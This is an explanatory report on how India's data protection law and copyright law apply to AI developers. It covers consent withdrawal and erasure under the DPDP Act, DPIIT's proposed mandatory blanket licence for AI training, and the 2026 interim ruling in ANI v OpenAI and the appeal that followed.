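A year later, one customer withdraws her consent and asks the start-up to erase her chats. The start-up must stop training on them within a reasonable time and make its cloud provider stop too. Her withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful. The start-up must then erase the chats unless a law requires it to keep them, and the retention rule appears to require this for chats less than a year old. It can keep those for purposes such as government requests, but not for training.

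The Act does not mention models that have already learned from the data. If the model can reproduce her messages, she has a good argument that the start-up still holds her personal data and must do something about it. Her argument is much weaker if the model has only learned general patterns in how people discuss their careers. Retraining the model without her chats would settle the matter but would be expensive. Ikigai Law's article does not discuss the problem, and the Board or the courts will have to decide it.

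### The cost of a data protection officer

The Act requires only significant data fiduciaries to appoint a data protection officer. Other data fiduciaries must publish contact details for someone who can answer questions about personal data, and in a small firm that can be an existing employee. But participants at Ikigai Law's Bengaluru roundtable in March 2024 called the requirement for a data protection officer a "huge cost centre", and the firm reported this without comment.

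IAPP's *Startups, developers say PDPB will increase compliance costs for companies* (2021) reports that Bengaluru start-ups made the same complaint to a parliamentary committee about an earlier bill, so the participants may have been repeating a familiar worry. The worry has some basis, because designation as a significant data fiduciary does not depend on a company's size. A ten-person start-up with the medical records of millions of people could qualify. But from May 2027, the government will also be able to exempt start-ups from several provisions, including all the extra duties that come with designation. For most small AI companies, the larger costs are likely to be managing consent and reporting every breach.

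### Too prescriptive or too vague

Nehaa Chaudhari, a partner at Ikigai Law, objected to the draft Rules in January 2025. "Overly prescriptive language hinders companies from making risk-based decisions," she told Outlook India, adding that companies should be free to decide what works best in their circumstances. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, by contrast, thought the drafting was vague. In the same article, he called this "an intentional form of flexibility" that would let the government apply the law when it saw fit.

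Chaudhari and Gupta can both be right, because Chaudhari wanted companies to have more discretion and Gupta wanted the state to have less. The final Rules gave Chaudhari a little of what she asked for. SFLC.in found that MeitY had softened the security requirements by turning some measures into examples and adding "wherever applicable" to others. The breach rule did not change, and it best supports her objection because it leaves companies no room to judge whether a breach is serious.

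Gupta's criticism has proved more accurate. The new retention rule requires companies to keep a year of data, partly so that the government can ask for it, and the government can forbid a company from telling the people whose data it requests. He also predicted that the Board would lack the staff to examine breaches, and almost two years later it has no members.

SFLC.in complained in its comments that the Rules do not explain how a company should confirm that an adult is the child's parent, or when it can accept the family's own declaration. An AI company with teenage users would probably prefer a more specific rule to a looser one here, because guessing wrong could lead to a fine.

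## Copyright and AI training: the licence proposal and ANI v OpenAI

Training a language model requires copying a great deal of text. Under India's Copyright Act, 1957, anyone who reproduces or stores a work without the owner's permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Section 52 lists the exceptions, including "fair dealing" for purposes such as criticism, review and "private or personal use, including research". An Indian court has to fit a use into one of the listed purposes, whereas an American court can decide that a new kind of use is fair even if no statute mentions it. India also has no exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works in bulk, which several other countries allow.

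Whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission therefore depends largely on whether training counts as research. In December 2025 a government committee proposed to avoid the question by giving developers a compulsory licence that they would have to pay for. Seven months later a judge provisionally held that existing law let OpenAI train on articles from the news agency ANI without paying.

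### The proposed licence

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright policy, set up the committee in April 2025. Its members came from DPIIT, MeitY, NASSCOM, legal practice and universities. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted a blanket exception for text and data mining, and a few would have let owners opt out. The content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing, under which an owner can refuse or name a price. The committee recommended neither in its working paper, DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). By a majority, it proposed a "mandatory blanket license", which Ikigai Law described in detail. It would work like this:

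1. A developer trains on any copyrighted works it has lawfully accessed, without asking. The owners cannot refuse.
2. The developer sends a summary of its training data to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT).
3. Once the developer commercialises the system, it pays CRCAT a percentage of the system's worldwide gross revenue every year. A committee appointed by the government sets the percentage and revises it every three years, and the courts can review it.
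4. CRCAT divides the money between classes of work, such as text and music, according to how much of each the developer reported using.
5. One organisation for each class pays the owners who have registered their works, including owners who are not its members.

Some classes of work have no such organisation yet. CRCAT would hold their share for up to three years. If no organisation had been set up by then, it would transfer the share to a welfare fund for creators in that field.

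Developers would also owe royalties on systems they had already trained. If an owner sued for unpaid royalties, a developer that denied using the work would have to prove it hadn't. The phrase "lawfully accessed" presumably excludes pirated copies and paywalled articles the developer hasn't paid for.

### What a novelist might receive

Suppose a company in Hyderabad sells a chatbot that earns ₹1,000 crore (10 billion rupees) a year worldwide, including ₹50 crore from India, and the royalty rate is 1 per cent. All the figures in this example are invented.

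The company owes ₹10 crore. It reports that text made up 70 per cent of its training material, so ₹7 crore goes to the organisation for text. If owners have registered 140,000 works and the organisation pays the same for each, every work earns ₹500. A novelist with three registered novels receives ₹1,500, but one who never registered receives nothing, even though the company trained on her books too.

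The payment is 1 per cent of the company's total revenue but 20 per cent of its Indian revenue. A foreign company with few Indian customers might decide that the Indian market isn't worth that much. The company would also owe the royalty in years when it made a loss, because the royalty is a share of revenue, not profit.

### Objections from creators and developers

Creators object mainly to losing the right to refuse. Publishers also fear opaque valuations and government rates that underprice their work, Ikigai Law reported in TechTicker. The committee replied that a right to opt out mostly helps large owners. A small creator may not know the right exists, has little power to negotiate and can't easily check whether a developer has respected it. To address concerns about price, the committee proposed that courts could review the rates and that a body made up of rights holders' own organisations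 would collect the payments. Owners could therefore challenge a rate they thought too low, but could not withdraw their work.

The committee argued that opt-outs are largely ineffective unless developers fully disclose their training data, and that requiring them to do so could hinder innovation. Its own plan weakens this argument because it also depends on disclosure. CRCAT splits the money according to each developer's report. A summary is less work than a full list but harder to check, and a developer that overstated its use of text would move money from musicians to publishers.

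Developers object to paying at all. NASSCOM dissented from the committee's recommendation and, according to TechTicker, called the scheme a "tax on innovation". It wanted an exception for commercial and non-commercial mining of lawfully accessed works. Under its proposal, owners of freely available material could opt out with a machine-readable notice, and other owners could reserve their rights in contracts. The committee replied that a free exception for commercial use would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation". It also expected a single licence to spare start-ups long negotiations that only large companies can afford.

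Researchers at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, raised more practical objections in the Deccan Herald. They pointed out that nobody can say how much one work contributed to a particular answer from a model. The committee's flat percentage makes this unnecessary for calculating what a developer owes, but doesn't solve the problem of dividing the money among creators. In the example above, a novel that took ten years earns the same ₹500 as a pamphlet written in an afternoon. The committee would also let organisations pay according to value, but someone would then have to judge each work's worth. The researchers expected large content aggregators to collect most of the money, as they say happens in music streaming.

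They also warned that AI companies might leave India or stop training on Indian material, which would produce models that understand the country poorly. A royalty on worldwide revenue could realistically lead companies to leave. Avoiding Indian works would be harder, since Indian writing is all over the web and a developer that denied using it would have to prove it.

### Ikigai Law's two articles

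Ikigai Law's two articles on the working paper explain the plan well but give little idea of what the firm thinks of it. The first, from 15 December 2025, is unsigned. Mondaq republished both and appears to credit the second to Ayush Menon. Neither article quotes Rastogi on copyright or mentions a submission from the firm to DPIIT.

The December article is nearly all summary. It explains that the committee regarded infringement as a matter for the courts to decide case by case, and saw little use in widening the fair dealing exception. Fair dealing is a defence, so a company deciding whether to spend money on training a model cannot be sure the exception will protect it until someone has sued and a court has ruled.

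Ikigai Law gave its own view in the article's last two paragraphs, calling the plan "a fundamental market recalibration" with trade-offs for everyone. Developers would gain legal certainty and access to large datasets but would have to share their revenue. Creators would lose the right to withhold their work but gain a "guaranteed new revenue stream". The firm didn't say whether either bargain was a good one. "Guaranteed" is too generous, because only registered works qualify for royalties, according to the same article.

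TechTicker's December 2025 issue, published in mid-January 2026, is a little more critical. By then DPIIT had extended the deadline for comments from 7 January to 6 February. The issue reported that some start-up founders were worried about compliance costs and bureaucracy, and that legal experts welcomed the certainty but disliked the loss of consent. The firm itself predicted that charging for existing systems would be among the most debated points. It also wrote that "there are real concerns with the Working Paper", but did not specify which of the concerns it shared.

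The newsletter is less reliable than the December article or the working paper on two points. It reported that NASSCOM wanted a broad exception for text and data mining but did not mention the opt-out, which makes NASSCOM's position look harsher on creators than it was. It also called the disclosure duty "high-level", whereas the December article referred to a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the datasets, a difference that matters to developers estimating their paperwork.

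### ANI's case against OpenAI

Asian News International (ANI), a news agency based in Delhi, became the first Indian media company to sue OpenAI when it filed a case in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. ANI objected to OpenAI training ChatGPT on its articles. It also said that the chatbot's answers reproduced or paraphrased its reports and sometimes attributed false statements to it. ANI asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from storing, reproducing or otherwise using its work until the end of the case.

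The Digital News Publishers Association, whose members include The Times Group, Hindustan Times and The Hindu, joined the case on ANI's side, according to Jha in *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*. CMS's case tracker, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, lists three organisations that supported OpenAI, including the Broadband India Forum.

OpenAI first argued that the Delhi court could not hear the case because it trains its models on servers outside India. SCC Online's *Khaitan & Co. represents OpenAI, the Developers of ChatGPT* describes the company's other defences from the side of its lawyers. OpenAI argued that training on publicly accessible articles is fair dealing and needs no licence. It added that it does not train on paywalled content and that publishers can block access through standard web protocols. It also said that ChatGPT's answers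 share facts with ANI's reports but do not copy their wording, and that the false attributions were rare and quickly addressed.

### The order of 24 July 2026

Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction in a 135-page order. It was the first Indian ruling to apply the fair dealing exception to AI training.

He rejected OpenAI's objection to the court's jurisdiction. According to BananaIP, he relied on a provision of the Copyright Act that let ANI sue in Delhi because its registered office is there, and also considered that OpenAI offers its services to users in India. This settles which court can hear the dispute but not whether Indian copyright law covers copying on a server abroad. On that point, he held that Indian law applied because ANI's content was accessed from India.

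On training, he accepted that storing the articles, even temporarily, engaged ANI's right to control reproduction, according to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*. But he found the storage was private use and research, and therefore fair dealing. OpenAI's commercial purpose did not rule this out, because the exception does not expressly exclude commercial use.

Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, traced much of this reasoning to a 2004 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that a law library could copy legal materials for lawyers, and that lawyers working for profit could still be doing research. The Canadian exception at the time covered "research or private study" as alternatives. India's covers "private or personal use, including research", which can be read as allowing research only when it is private or personal. ANI therefore has a better argument from the wording than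 the Canadian publishers had, and a product with millions of users is hard to describe as personal use.

ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers failed mostly on the evidence. Its examples concerned articles published after the relevant models were trained, so they could not show that a model had memorised anything. ChatGPT can answer questions about recent news by looking up web pages and summarising them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Justice Bansal found that the resulting answers were not substantially similar to ANI's reports. ANI could present examples based on older articles at trial, if it has any.

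He also thought an injunction would harm the public, and worried about its effect on the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many without paying, and on Indian companies developing their own models. In *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Thyagarajan quotes him as writing that building a model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from multiple sources.

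None of this settles the law, because a judge deciding on an interim injunction asks whether the claimant's case is good enough to justify an order before trial, without seeing the full evidence. Justice Bansal recorded that his findings have no bearing on the final outcome, and Chambers likewise advises businesses that the legality of training remains open for trial. The order may still be influential in practice. SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) observed that interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have an influence far beyond their formal weight, and this one is long and thoroughly reasoned.

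### The appeal

ANI appealed in September to a two-judge bench of the same court. On 15 September, the judges declined to restrain OpenAI before hearing its side, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content* (2026). They asked OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The appeal appears to be undecided.

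ANI's main argument is that section 52 does not allow commercial exploitation on this scale and that Justice Bansal widened it beyond what Parliament wrote. Srivastava, in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, reports two others. The first is that OpenAI has called ANI's articles a minuscule fraction of its training data, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that losing them would damage AI development. This is a good point about ANI alone, but every other publisher could then ask for the same order. ANI also asks why OpenAI buys licences from publishers such as the Financial Times if it can train on their articles for free. The Financial Times keeps most of its articles behind a paywall, so OpenAI may be paying for access it would otherwise lack. The licences still show that a market for news content exists, and a court can consider that when deciding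 whether a use is fair.

OpenAI is challenging a different part of the order. In a filing of 21 November, it argued that merely accessing content does not breach copyright and that Indian law does not apply to training on servers abroad, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). ANI replied that the training begins with taking content from its website in India. If OpenAI wins the argument about servers abroad, Indian publishers may be unable to challenge training done abroad in Indian courts, whatever the judges decide about fair dealing.

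### What the order means for the licence

The committee had doubted that developers could rely on fair dealing, but it did not settle the point. If Justice Bansal's view stands, developers will get for free much of what the committee wants them to pay for. The committee was offering legal certainty in return for royalties. Companies that expect to win in court would value that certainty less, so NASSCOM's members would have even less reason to accept the plan.

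The order doesn't prevent the government from going ahead, because Justice Bansal was interpreting the Copyright Act as it stands, and Parliament can amend it to require payment. His remark about licences from multiple sources is also a weak objection to the committee's plan. The committee rejected voluntary licensing for a similar reason, and so proposed a single licence with a single payment.

A win for ANI would make the licence much more attractive to developers, because without it they would face claims from every publisher whose work they had copied. If OpenAI wins on foreign training, Parliament would probably have to charge companies that train abroad for selling AI systems in India, instead of for copying the works, in order to collect royalties from them.
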